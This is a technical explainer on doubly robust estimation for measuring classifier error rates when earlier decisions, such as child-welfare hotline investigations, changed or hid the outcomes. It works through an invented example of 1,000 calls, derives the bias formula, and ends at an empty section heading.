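# Doubly robust estimation for evaluating classifiers when outcomes depend on past decisions

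## Judging a classifier when past decisions changed or hid the outcomes

Doubly robust estimation is a statistical method for finding an average when earlier decisions changed or hid some of the values. It combines a model that predicts the missing values with a model that predicts which cases are missing them. In large samples, the estimate is accurate if either model is correct. Statisticians developed the method for missing data and causal inference. Researchers who study risk prediction have since used it to measure how often a classifier errs when a doctor, judge or caseworker has already acted on the test cases.

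Child-welfare hotlines illustrate the difficulty. American agencies received an estimated 4,365,000 referrals, or reports alleging maltreatment, in 2024, according to federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). A call worker either screens a referral in, which opens an investigation of the family, or screens it out. In 2023, 47.5% of referrals were screened in across the 46 states that count both screened-in and screened-out referrals, according to the federal report *Child Maltreatment 2023*. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have been able to consult a statistical risk score since August 2016. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) describes the score as an aid to staff, who still make the decision.

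A model can be very good at predicting which families will be reported to the hotline again if nobody investigates, and still look poor on old records. Workers investigated many of the families at highest risk, and some of those families got help and had no second call. The evaluator counts the model's high-risk predictions for them as false alarms. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) analyses this case, and most of the notation below comes from that paper.

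### The quantities to measure

For each case, the covariates X are the facts on record when the worker made the decision T. T = 0 is the baseline decision, under which the agency wants to judge risk, and T = 1 is the alternative. Y is the recorded outcome, with Y = 1 for the bad one. On the hotline, X contains the details of the call and the family's history with the county, T = 1 means a worker opened an investigation, and Y = 1 means another referral arrived within six months. The evaluated classifier gives each case a score ŝ between 0 and 1. A cut-off turns the score into a label Ŷ, and Ŷ = 1 flags the case as high risk.

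The potential outcomes Y⁰ and Y¹ are the outcomes a case would have under T = 0 and T = 1, respectively. We never observe both for the same case. Y⁰ is also called the counterfactual outcome, even though it is the actual outcome for a screened-out call.

The baseline decision is usually obvious (no tutor for the student, release for the defendant, no investigation for the call), but the outcome takes more care to choose. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), the first version of the Allegheny tool gave each child two scores: the risk of placement outside the home within two years if workers screened the call in, and the risk of re-referral within two years if they screened it out. The first predicts a Y¹ and the second a Y⁰, but for different events. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes a later model that estimates the chance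 that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. Coston and colleagues used re-referral in their study because placement is observed only for investigated cases, so no amount of placement data would let them estimate the risk under no investigation.

With Y⁰ in hand, Coston and colleagues take the ordinary measures of a classifier and put Y⁰ where Y used to stand:

- The counterfactual true positive rate (TPR) is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 1). Of the cases that would turn out badly under the baseline decision, it is the share that the classifier flags.
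- The counterfactual false positive rate (FPR) is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 0), the share flagged among cases that would turn out well.
- Counterfactual precision is P(Y⁰ = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the share of flagged cases that would turn out badly.
- Counterfactual calibration holds when E[Y⁰ | r₁ ≤ ŝ ≤ r₂] ≈ (r₁ + r₂)/2. Among cases with scores in a narrow band, the rate of bad outcomes under the baseline decision should match the scores.

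Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, use a subgroup version of calibration for clinical risk models. They ask whether E[Y⁰ − ŝ | Z = z] equals zero for every kind of patient z.

Evaluating a classifier against Y⁰ instead of Y can reverse the conclusion. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where anyone who gets a tutor passes the exam, but only boys get tutors because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice. Suppose a model perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor. It has no errors measured against Y⁰, but measured against the exam results it has a higher false positive rate for boys, because some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed.

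Conversely, a model with equal observed error rates across groups can have unequal counterfactual error rates, which are the ones that matter. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, simulated a tutoring scheme in which 60% of the minority students who needed a tutor already got one, against 40% of the majority students. Their hypothetical predictor had an observed false positive rate of 0.1 and false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups. The counterfactual true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups if tutoring has no effect, but if tutoring always works, their set-up implies a rate of 0.38 for the minority and 0.52 for the majority.

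### Three assumptions that connect Y⁰ to the records

The records don't include Y⁰ for any case with T = 1, so an evaluator needs assumptions to draw any conclusions about it, and three are standard.

Consistency says that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the decision the case actually received:

Y = T·Y¹ + (1 − T)·Y⁰

This looks like a definition, but it can fail if the decision in one case changes the outcome of another, or if "treated" covers several different things. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, think the second problem is especially likely in health records, where staff log treatments in passing and nobody has defined them for research. For the hotline, Coston and colleagues argue that investigating one family is unlikely to change what happens in another case, and they set the decision to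 the same value for all the children in a family.

Exchangeability says that, once X is fixed, the past decision carries no further information about Y⁰:

Y⁰ ⊥ T | X

This assumption is also called unconfoundedness, ignorability or "no unmeasured confounding". It requires X to include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of a violation, in which a judge or caseworker reacts to a person's demeanour, which no database records. Nobody can tell from the records whether this has happened, because the comparison would need the unobserved Y⁰ for the T = 1 cases.

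The covariates in X can differ from the classifier's inputs. Boyer and colleagues allow a model that uses a few easy measurements while the evaluator adjusts for many more covariates, and Mishler and colleagues need to see only the classifier's output. If that output depends on facts outside X, the evaluator can add the output to X. Boyer and colleagues warn against adding any variable that would itself create a link between the decision and Y⁰, so choosing the covariates takes knowledge of the subject.

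Positivity, or overlap, says that every kind of case had some chance of the baseline decision. Write π(X) = P(T = 1 | X) for the propensity. Then the condition is

P(π(X) < 1) = 1

Evaluation against Y⁰ requires only that workers leave some calls of every type uninvestigated. If they always investigate a type of call, its Y⁰ is never observed. Types they never investigate are no problem, since all their outcomes are outcomes under T = 0. Fixed rules easily produce cases with no variation in the decision. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, mention guidelines that recommend treatment for every patient above some risk. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts everyone whose score clears a threshold. After the model is deployed, all the labeled cases have the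 same covariate value and y = 1. Training on the accepted cases alone can then end arbitrarily far from the model that would be best for the population its own use creates. Coston and colleagues suggest dropping cases whose decision is nearly certain, arguing that nobody needs a risk score for them.

The three assumptions together turn an unseen quantity into one that the records can supply:

E[Y⁰ | X] = E[Y⁰ | X, T = 0]  (exchangeability)

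E[Y⁰ | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]  (consistency)

Positivity guarantees that cases with T = 0 exist at each value of X, so the right-hand side is defined. The right-hand side, written μ₀(X), is the outcome model, the chance of a bad outcome given X among the cases that received the baseline decision. Averaging μ₀(X) over all cases, whatever decision each received, gives E[Y⁰].

Boyer and colleagues prove that a model's performance under a hypothetical decision can be recovered even when the model is badly wrong. An evaluation method needs this property, since its purpose is to find out whether the model is wrong.

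### A worked example with 1,000 calls

The following invented data set has 1,000 hotline calls of three types, and call type is the only covariate. Every count equals its expected value, so there is no sampling error. The three assumptions hold.

| Group | Calls | Ŷ | π | μ₀ | Re-referrals when T = 0 | Re-referrals when T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 32 of 320 | 4 of 80 |
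| 2 | 300 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 45 of 150 | 15 of 150 |
| 3 | 300 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 36 of 60 | 24 of 240 |

Workers investigated 470 of the 1,000 calls, close to the national share. They mostly chose the riskiest calls, and investigating made families less likely to come back to the hotline. In group 3, 60% of families came back if they were not investigated, compared with 10% if they were.

If nobody had investigated any call, the three groups would have produced 400 × 0.1 = 40, 300 × 0.3 = 90 and 300 × 0.6 = 180 re-referrals, or 310 in all. The classifier flags groups 2 and 3, which account for 270 of the 310, so its true counterfactual TPR is 270/310 = 0.871. Of the 690 families who would not have been re-referred, 330 are in the flagged groups, so the FPR is 330/690 = 0.478. Precision is 270/600 = 0.45.

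An evaluator with only the records can take two shortcuts, both of which Coston and colleagues describe as standard practice. One is to score the classifier against every recorded outcome and ignore T. The other is to drop the investigated calls and score the classifier on the rest.

| Method | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.871 | 0.478 | 0.45 |
| All observed outcomes | 0.769 | 0.569 | 0.20 |
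| T = 0 cases only | 0.717 | 0.309 | 0.386 |

The full set of observed outcomes contains 36, 60 and 60 re-referrals, a total of 156 instead of 310. Of these, 120 are in the flagged groups, so the TPR is 120/156 and the precision is 120/600. The investigations removed most of the bad outcomes from the groups where the classifier had predicted them. Each removal makes a correct flag look like a false alarm, so precision falls by more than half and the FPR rises to 480/844.

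Past decisions distort measured calibration in the same way. Suppose the classifier gave the three groups perfectly calibrated scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The recorded rates are 0.09, 0.20 and 0.20, so group 3's scores would look three times too high. Pajouheshnia and colleagues point out that a model of untreated risk will seem to overestimate risk in any data set where some patients received an effective treatment, however doctors chose those patients. Neher and Wolfson repeat the warning for current clinical models. An agency that lowered its scores to match the recorded rates would wrongly suggest to its workers that the families who gain most from an investigation hardly need one.

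Restricting the test to T = 0 cases removes that problem, because every remaining outcome is Y⁰. The rates within each group (32/320, 45/150 and 36/60) now equal μ₀, but the mix of groups is wrong. Group 3 makes up 30% of all calls but only 11% of those that workers screened out (60 of 530), while the low-risk calls of group 1 make up 60% instead of 40%. Group 1 supplies 32 of the 113 re-referrals, and the classifier misses all of them, so the TPR drops to 81/113. Group 1 is also overrepresented among the families who did not come back, and the classifier flags no group 1 calls, so the FPR falls to 129/417. Precision is too low because the flagged calls are now 150 from group 2 and 60 from group 3, whereas the full set of calls has 300 from each.

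If workers had investigated a random 47% of each group, the shortcut would have given the right answer from a smaller sample. Similarly, Pajouheshnia and colleagues found in simulations that excluding treated patients gave correct estimates only when the simulated doctors assigned treatment at random.

Here one shortcut overstates the FPR and the other understates it, while both understate the TPR, so an evaluator cannot assume that the true rates lie between the two estimates. The T = 0 cases still contain the information needed to correct the estimates, because their rates are right within each group. The evaluator can restore the proper mix of groups by predicting Y⁰ for every call or by giving more weight to the kinds of call that workers seldom screened out. The doubly robust estimate combines these two methods.

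### When the decision hides the outcome

On the hotline the decision changes the outcome, but in many other settings it prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, and a hospital has no diagnosis for a patient nobody tested. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation, using the case of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns only if the judge releases the defendant.

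The same mathematics applies if T = 1 means "label missing". Y⁰ is the outcome the evaluator would see if the bank approved the loan or the doctor ordered the test, and Y = Y⁰ whenever T = 0. Y¹ is not needed, since a refused loan has no repayment record. The derivation of E[Y⁰ | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0] is unchanged. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) state it in this form in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, except that they use 1 to mean the label is present. Ulichney and Coston (2026) explain in *Beyond the Training Distribution* that if selection depends only on recorded features, selective labelling is a case of what the missing-data literature calls "missing at random". Their result covers any fixed predictor, including a language model that assigns scores.

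If the 1,000 cases were loan applications, with 470 refusals and Y = 1 for default, the last column of the data table would be blank. Scoring all observed outcomes would then be the same as scoring only the T = 0 cases, and both would give the wrong answers 0.717, 0.309 and 0.386.

Bail falls between the two situations. Liu and colleagues note that a defendant in jail cannot fail to appear, so a clerk could reasonably record a zero. Filling in zeros for all 470 missing labels in the example leaves the TPR at 0.717 but raises the FPR to 519/887 = 0.585 and lowers precision to 81/600 = 0.135. An evaluator would notice a blank label but could mistake a filled-in zero for an observed outcome.

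Some researchers doubt that adjusting for covariates is enough when the stakes are high and the hidden cases differ in kind from the observed ones. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies the prediction of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. It uses standard metrics for patients whose outcome is certain and relies on experts' best guesses for the others. The guesses are imperfect and take a good deal of expert time, but they bring in knowledge that may never have reached the database, which is an advantage wherever exchangeability is in doubt.

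### Error rates and the value of a policy

The counterfactual error rates measure a predictor's errors, not how many bad outcomes an agency would prevent by acting on its predictions. Estimating that number, the value of a decision policy, also requires Y¹. Coston and colleagues consider the error rates most directly relevant where people make the final decision and want to intervene on the riskiest cases, as in child welfare, where agencies must respond to any child in apparent danger. They suggest other measures, such as rank correlation, for agencies that would rather reach the cases most responsive to an intervention, and note that doubly robust estimation can be adapted to those measures too.

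In the example, suppose workers investigated every call that the classifier flags and no others. If the T = 1 column accurately reflects Y¹ in each group, which requires a second exchangeability assumption, there would be 40 + 30 + 30 = 100 re-referrals, compared with 310 with no investigations and 156 under the workers' actual decisions. The policy would also require 600 investigations, while the workers made 470. If investigations had no effect in group 3, the same policy would lead to 250 re-referrals, but the classifier's TPR, FPR and precision would be unchanged because none of them involves Y¹.

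Liu and colleagues also distinguish targeting on baseline risk, E[Y⁰ | X], from targeting on the effect of the intervention, E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X]. They cite a study of American unemployment insurance in which a better model predicted how long claimants would stay on benefits, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much claimants gained from re-employment services. They also give reasons to target on risk anyway, including the view that help should go to the worst-off. In that case, the counterfactual error rates are the right measure.

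A third task is to compare decision-makers. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) treat a judge's bail decision as a classification of Y⁰, so cash bail is a false positive if the person would have stayed out of trouble without it. They randomly chose which hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, included a computed risk assessment for the judge. This let them estimate how the assessment changed judges' error rates without assuming exchangeability for the bail decisions. The assessment did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. Following it mechanically tended to produce worse decisions than the judges made, mainly because it led to more unnecessary cash bail.

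Comparing a classifier with past decisions is harder because some of the relevant outcomes were not observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls a microlending project in which it was easy to check the loans that officers had approved and the algorithm would have refused, but impossible to check those that officers had refused and the algorithm would have approved. In the hotline data, the relevant outcomes are missing for the 80 group 1 calls that workers investigated and the classifier would have passed over. For every other call, either the workers and the classifier agree, so both are right or both are wrong, or Y⁰ was recorded. If none of those 80 families would have come back without an investigation, the classifier makes 32 fewer errors than the workers did across the 1,000 calls. If all of them would have, it makes 128 more.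 Assuming exchangeability narrows this range to a single figure of 16 fewer errors, because 8 of the 80 would have come back.

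## Building the doubly robust estimate of an average outcome

True and false positive rates are ratios of averages that involve Y⁰, so the evaluator first needs to estimate one such average. The simplest is E[Y⁰], the overall rate of bad outcomes under the baseline decision, which is 0.31 for the 1,000 hotline calls. Both shortcuts underestimate it, giving 0.156 from all recorded outcomes and 0.213 from the screened-out calls alone (113 of 530).

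### The plug-in estimate and inverse-propensity weighting

The plug-in estimate predicts Y⁰ for every case and averages the predictions. The evaluator fits an outcome model μ̂₀ to the T = 0 cases (the hat marks an estimated function), applies it to all n cases and computes

plug-in = (1/n) Σ μ̂₀(Xᵢ)

If the model has learned the right rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the result is 0.31.

Mistakes in the predictions carry over into the average. If the model ignores call type and predicts 0.20 for everyone, roughly the rate among screened-out calls, the plug-in estimate is 0.20. Kennedy (2022) points out in *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning* that the bias of the plug-in is the average error of the outcome model over all cases. Using a more flexible method doesn't automatically fix this, because a method tuned to predict individual cases well usually accepts some bias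 in exchange for less noise, and that bias remains after averaging.

Inverse-propensity weighting (IPW) uses only the outcomes that someone observed. Workers screened out 60 of the 300 calls in group 3, so each of the 60 has to stand for itself and four investigated calls, and it gets a weight of 5. In general the weight is 1/(1 − π), because 1 − π is the chance of seeing a case's Y⁰:

IPW = (1/n) Σ (1 − Tᵢ)Yᵢ / (1 − π̂(Xᵢ))

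The factor 1 − Tᵢ is zero for an investigated call, so its recorded outcome is not counted in the sum. The weights in the three groups are 1.25, 2 and 5, and the estimated number of re-referrals is 32 × 1.25 + 45 × 2 + 36 × 5 = 310, which is the correct number.

IPW needs no outcome model, but it depends entirely on the propensity. An evaluator who assumes that workers investigated half of every kind of call will give every screened-out call a weight of 2 and get an estimate of 113 × 2/1,000 = 0.226.

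Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, describe a considerable debate among statisticians over which of these two methods to prefer. Each method works when its own model is correct, but with observational records nobody can be sure that either model is. Bang and Robins recommend an estimator that needs only one of the two models to be correct.

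### The pseudo-outcome φ

The doubly robust estimate starts from the plug-in and uses the screened-out cases to measure how far off it is. For every case, the evaluator computes a pseudo-outcome

φ = μ₀(X) + (1 − T)(Y − μ₀(X)) / (1 − π(X))

with the fitted functions in place of μ₀ and π, and then averages φ over all n cases. Coston and colleagues use this form for E[Y⁰] and note that survey statisticians know it as the generalised regression estimator.

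Every case has a prediction, μ₀(X). The residual Y − μ₀(X) measures the prediction's error only where Y is Y⁰, so the factor 1 − T sets it to zero for investigated cases. Dividing by 1 − π(X) scales up each remaining residual to account for similar cases whose Y⁰ is unobserved. The weighted residuals therefore estimate the outcome model's average error over all cases, and adding them to the predictions corrects for it.

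Here is the correction at work on the outcome model that predicts 0.2 for everyone, with the right propensities:

| Group | Re-referrals seen | Re-referrals predicted | Residual total | Weight | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 64 | −32 | 1.25 | −40 |
| 2 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 36 | 12 | 24 | 5 | 120 |

The corrections add up to 110 re-referrals, or 0.11 per call, so the estimate is 0.20 + 0.11 = 0.31. Without the weights, the correction would be the plain average of the residuals, 7/530 = 0.013, and the estimate would be 0.213, the same as the rate among the screened-out calls.

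With both nuisance functions right, φ takes these values:

| Group | Investigated | Screened out, no re-referral | Screened out, re-referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.025 | 1.225 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −2.4 | 2.6 |

Only averages of φ are meaningful. A single value, such as −2.4, is not a probability or a prediction for one family. In group 3, 240 calls at 0.6, 24 at −2.4 and 36 at 2.6 add up to 180, the correct number of re-referrals. In a small sample, even the average can fall outside 0 to 1, which Kennedy mentions as a drawback of the method.

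### The same formula as a correction to IPW

Rearranging the terms of φ gives

φ = (1 − T)Y / (1 − π(X)) + μ₀(X)(T − π(X)) / (1 − π(X))

The first term is the IPW term and the second is an "augmentation", so many papers call the method augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW). *Sufficient Covariate, Propensity Variable and Doubly Robust Estimation* (2015) presents both versions side by side.

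If the propensity is right, the augmentation averages zero whatever outcome model is used, because T − π averages zero at every X. In group 3, each investigated call adds 0.6 and each screened-out call subtracts 0.6 × 0.8/0.2 = 2.4. The group has 240 investigated calls and 60 screened-out calls, so the sum is 144 − 144 = 0.

The augmentation still helps because real counts differ from their expected values. Suppose workers happened to screen out 70 of the group 3 calls instead of 60, and 42 of those families came back, which is still 60%. IPW with the correct weight of 5 now counts 210 re-referrals in group 3 instead of 180, and the estimate rises to 0.34. The augmentation is 230 × 0.6 − 70 × 2.4 = −30, which brings the estimate back to 0.31. Even the crude model that predicts 0.2 for everyone would lower the estimate to 0.33.

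When both models are correct, the augmented estimator is at least as precise as plain IPW in large samples, according to *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019). A very poor outcome model can make it less precise than IPW. Bang and Robins acknowledge this but expect models bad enough to cause serious trouble to be rare.

### Proof of double robustness

We treat μ̂₀ and π̂ as fixed functions that the evaluator fitted on other data, and we require π̂ to be below 1. They can otherwise be arbitrarily inaccurate. We write φ̂ for the pseudo-outcome computed from them.

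Start with the residual term at a given value of X. It is zero unless T = 0, which happens with probability 1 − π, and among T = 0 cases the average of Y is μ₀ by definition. So

E[(1 − T)(Y − μ̂₀) | X] = (1 − π)(μ₀ − μ̂₀)

Divide by 1 − π̂ and add the prediction:

E[φ̂ | X] = μ̂₀ + (1 − π)(μ₀ − μ̂₀)/(1 − π̂)

Subtract μ₀, the value we want, and collect the terms:

E[φ̂ | X] − μ₀ = (μ₀ − μ̂₀) × [(1 − π)/(1 − π̂) − 1] = (π̂ − π)(μ₀ − μ̂₀)/(1 − π̂)

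Finally, average over X. Under the assumptions of the previous section E[μ₀(X)] = E[Y⁰], so

**bias = E[(π̂ − π)(μ₀ − μ̂₀)/(1 − π̂)]**

The bias is zero if either model is right, even if the other is wrong, because a correct outcome model makes μ₀ − μ̂₀ zero everywhere and a correct propensity model makes π̂ − π zero everywhere. This property is called double robustness. The bias formula is exact at any sample size. When the evaluator estimates the functions from data, the bias goes to zero as the sample grows if at least one estimate approaches the truth and π̂ stays away from 1.

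The bias is an average over X of the product of the two models' errors, so the estimate is unbiased if at least one model is right at each X, even if neither is right everywhere. For example, it would be unbiased if the propensity model were accurate for calls about neglect and the outcome model were accurate for all other calls.

Exchangeability and consistency are needed only for the last step, which equates E[μ₀(X)] with E[Y⁰]. If workers reacted to something outside X, the estimate would still converge to E[μ₀(X)], but that would generally no longer equal E[Y⁰]. Perfect propensity and outcome models would not fix this, since both condition on the same incomplete X.

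### The four combinations in the example

Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2026), in *Rescuing double robustness*, split the doubly robust estimate into three averages, which makes the cancellation easy to follow:

doubly robust = plug-in + IPW − (1/n) Σ (1 − Tᵢ)μ̂₀(Xᵢ)/(1 − π̂(Xᵢ))

The last average applies the IPW weights to the predictions instead of the outcomes. In the table, the wrong outcome model predicts 0.2 for everyone and the wrong propensity is 0.5 for everyone.

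| Outcome model | Propensity | Plug-in | IPW | Weighted predictions | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.31 | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.20 | 0.226 | 0.212 | 0.214 |

The evaluator needs only one of the two models to be right, and doesn't need to know which. If the propensity model is right, the weighted predictions equal the plug-in estimate in expectation, so subtracting them from the sum of the plug-in and IPW estimates leaves the IPW estimate. If only the outcome model is right, they equal the IPW estimate in expectation, and the subtraction leaves the plug-in estimate.

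When both are wrong, the weighted predictions match neither, and the result is 0.214. The bias formula accounts for the whole error:

| Group | Share of calls | π̂ − π | μ₀ − μ̂₀ | 1 − π̂ | Contribution to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.024 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.072 |

The total is −0.096, and 0.31 − 0.096 = 0.214. Group 2 contributes nothing because 0.5 happens to be its true propensity.

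The correction multiplies the outcome model's error, μ̂₀ − μ₀, by 1 − r, where r = (1 − π)/(1 − π̂) is the weight the evaluator used divided by the right weight. In group 3 the evaluator used a weight of 2 where 5 was right, so r = 0.4 and the error shrinks from −0.4 to −0.24. In group 1 the weight was 2 instead of 1.25, so r = 1.6 and the correction overshoots, turning an error of 0.1 into one of −0.06. At any given X, the correction makes the error larger only if the weight is more than twice the right weight.

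That applies to one kind of case. Errors of opposite sign can cancel in the plug-in or IPW estimate yet remain in the doubly robust one. Here, with both models wrong, the doubly robust estimate is more accurate than the plug-in (0.20) but less accurate than IPW (0.226). Kang and Schafer (2007) found settings in which two wrong models were no better than one.

### Where the correction comes from

The argument so far shows that φ works, but not how to derive it. Kennedy's review gives a general recipe for finding such corrections, which applies to many quantities besides a mean. The recipe is to work out how the target would change if one case counted for slightly more in the population. The influence function gives this change for each possible case.

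For simplicity, we assume that X takes finitely many values and write p(x) for the share of cases with X = x. The target is Σ p(x)μ₀(x), a sum of products, so the product rule of calculus applies. Adding a case changes the shares p(x). If the case has T = 0, it also changes the rate μ₀(x) at its value of X.

If a screened-out call in group 3 whose family came back gets a small extra weight ε, group 3's share of the population grows. Group 3 has a rate of 0.6 and the population average is 0.31, so the target rises by (0.6 − 0.31)ε = 0.29ε. The call also raises the estimated rate in group 3. Screened-out group 3 calls are 6% of the population, so the rate rises by (1 − 0.6)ε/0.06 = 6.67ε. Group 3 makes up 30% of all calls, so the target rises by another 2ε, for a total of 2.29ε.

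The influence function is φ minus the target. For such a call φ is 2.6, so the influence function is 2.6 − 0.31 = 2.29. The weight of 5 comes from dividing the size of the group, 0.30, by the size of the part that supplies information about Y⁰, 0.06.

Kennedy then expands the plug-in's error like a Taylor series. The leading term is minus the average of the estimated influence function, so the evaluator can estimate it from the data and add it back. For E[Y⁰], the corrected estimate is exactly the average of φ̂. The remaining error involves only products of errors. It is the average of (1/π̂ − 1/π)(μ − μ̂)π, where Kennedy uses π for the chance of seeing the outcome. Replacing each π with 1 − π gives the bias formula proved above.

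By the same theory, no method can have a smaller worst-case error in large samples than the variance of the influence function allows, unless the evaluator assumes more about the population. The doubly robust estimate reaches that limit when the evaluator estimates both nuisance functions well enough.

### Origins in missing-data statistics

The estimator was first developed to handle incomplete data. *Estimation of Regression Coefficients When Some Regressors are not Always Observed* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, 1994) proposed a new class of estimators for studies in which some explanatory variables are missing for some people, by design or by accident. Bang and Robins credit the augmented IPW estimator to that paper and another from 1998.

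They credit the double robustness result to Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins (1999), who showed in *Adjusting for Nonignorable Drop-Out Using Semiparametric Nonresponse Models* that the existing estimator had the property and gave a general method for constructing others. *Propensity weighting plus adjustment in proportional hazards model is not doubly robust* (2023) traces the name to a 2000 paper by Robins, and finds the property, without the name, in a 1992 paper by Robins and colleagues on confounding. Bang and Robins (2005) used the term in their title, gave "doubly protected" as an alternative, and extended the method to data collected over several time points.

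According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Donald Rubin pointed out in 1978 that unseen counterfactual outcomes are a kind of missing data, which made it natural for a missing-data method to move into causal inference. Robins observed in 1986 that missing data can also be treated as a causal problem, with dropping out of a study as one more "treatment" a person might receive.

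Scharfstein and colleagues also found a version that needs only regression software. It fits the outcome model to the T = 0 cases with 1/(1 − π̂) as an extra covariate, then averages the model's predictions over all cases. In the example, this covariate equals 1.25, 2 or 5. Adding it to the useless constant outcome model and fitting an ordinary linear regression to the 530 screened-out calls gives predictions of 0.127, 0.229 and 0.636 for the three groups. Every prediction is wrong, but their average over the 1,000 calls is exactly 0.31. Least squares makes the products of the residuals and any covariate in the regression sum to zero. With this covariate, the weighted residuals therefore sum to zero, and the plug-in estimate is already doubly robust. With logistic regression, the estimate also stays between 0 and 1.

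Bang and Robins tested this version on 1,000 simulated datasets of 500 cases each, with a true mean of 1. The average error was −0.31 for IPW with a wrong propensity model and −0.36 for the plug-in with a wrong outcome model. For the doubly robust estimate, it was −0.02 when only the outcome model was wrong and 0.00 when only the propensity model was wrong.

The doubly robust estimate had a variance of 0.04 when the outcome model was right, the same as the plug-in, but this rose to 0.11 when the outcome model was wrong, the same as IPW. These conditions were favourable, because the "right" model in each run had the same formula that generated the data. Bang and Robins concede that in practice every model is wrong to some degree, but they support routine use by arguing that the bias will be small if either model is nearly correct.

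### Choosing covariates and learners

If only one of the nuisance functions omits a confounder (a fact that influenced both the decision and the outcome), the other can still correct the estimate, but if both omit it, both are wrong. It is therefore safer to include every confounder in both. Facts that emerge after the decision, such as what an investigator found in the home, must be left out because the decision affects them.

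Including a covariate in the propensity model can make the estimate noisier if the covariate predicts the decision but has no bearing on the outcome. Suppose the hotline assigns group 2 calls at random to two teams of equal size, one of which investigates 10% of them and the other 90%. The team is irrelevant to what happens to the family, so call type alone still satisfies exchangeability. Adding the team to the propensity model replaces the weight of 2 with weights of 10 for the first team and 1.11 for the second. The estimate remains unbiased, but the variance from the residuals in that group is 2.8 times as large. A routine that selects variables by how well they predict the decision would pick the team first. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* treats conventional variable selection as fine for the outcome model but not for the propensity model.

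The evaluator should fit the outcome model to T = 0 cases only, since an investigated call's record contains Y¹. Fitting it to all 1,000 calls would nearly double the sample, but the model would learn rates of 0.09, 0.20 and 0.20, and the plug-in would be 0.156. The right propensity would still correct this to 0.31. However, the estimate would then depend on the propensity being right. If the propensity were 0.5 for everyone, the doubly robust estimate would be 0.240, whereas an outcome model fitted to T = 0 cases would have given 0.31. Fitting one model to all the records with T as a feature is not enough either. Coston and colleagues tried this in their simulated data and found that it did not properly control for the effect of treatment.

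Because the T = 0 cases are mostly low-risk, a simple model fitted only to them will fit low-risk calls well and do badly on the calls that carry the largest weights. One remedy is to weight the cases by 1/(1 − π̂) during fitting. In the example, a constant fitted to the screened-out calls is 0.213 without weights and 0.31 with them. Coston and colleagues tried reweighting on the Allegheny data and saw no improvement, probably because they had plenty of data and a flexible model.

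Weighted fitting makes the plug-in doubly robust for linear or logistic regression with an intercept, but not for every kind of model. Medical researchers often combine propensity weights with an adjusted Cox model, the standard regression for time until an event, and some cite double robustness as the reason. That combination is not doubly robust, as a 2023 paper on the subject reports.

Almost any learner that produces probabilities can be used to estimate the nuisance functions. Coston and colleagues used logistic regression for their simulated data and random forests, which average many decision trees, for the Allegheny calls, which had more than 1,000 features. Flexible learners are more acceptable here than in a plug-in estimate because the bias formula multiplies the errors of the two models. If μ̂₀ is too low by 0.05 for everyone, the plug-in estimate is off by 0.05. If π̂ is also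 off by 0.05, around a value of 0.5, the doubly robust estimate is off by only about 0.005. The models also need to be fit on different cases from the ones they score, and valid confidence intervals require the two errors to shrink quickly enough.

The propensity model needs to be most accurate where investigation was likely, with π near 1. Overstating π by 0.1 raises the weight from 1.25 to 1.43 in group 1, but doubles it from 5 to 10 in group 3. A model can rank calls correctly by their chance of investigation and still make this error.

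The evaluated classifier's own score ŝ is a poor choice of outcome model, even when its developers trained it to predict Y⁰. A plug-in estimate built on ŝ would test the classifier against its own predictions and always find it perfectly calibrated. In the doubly robust version, only the weighted residuals could reveal the classifier's errors, so the result would depend entirely on the propensity model.

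## Estimating error rates, precision and calibration

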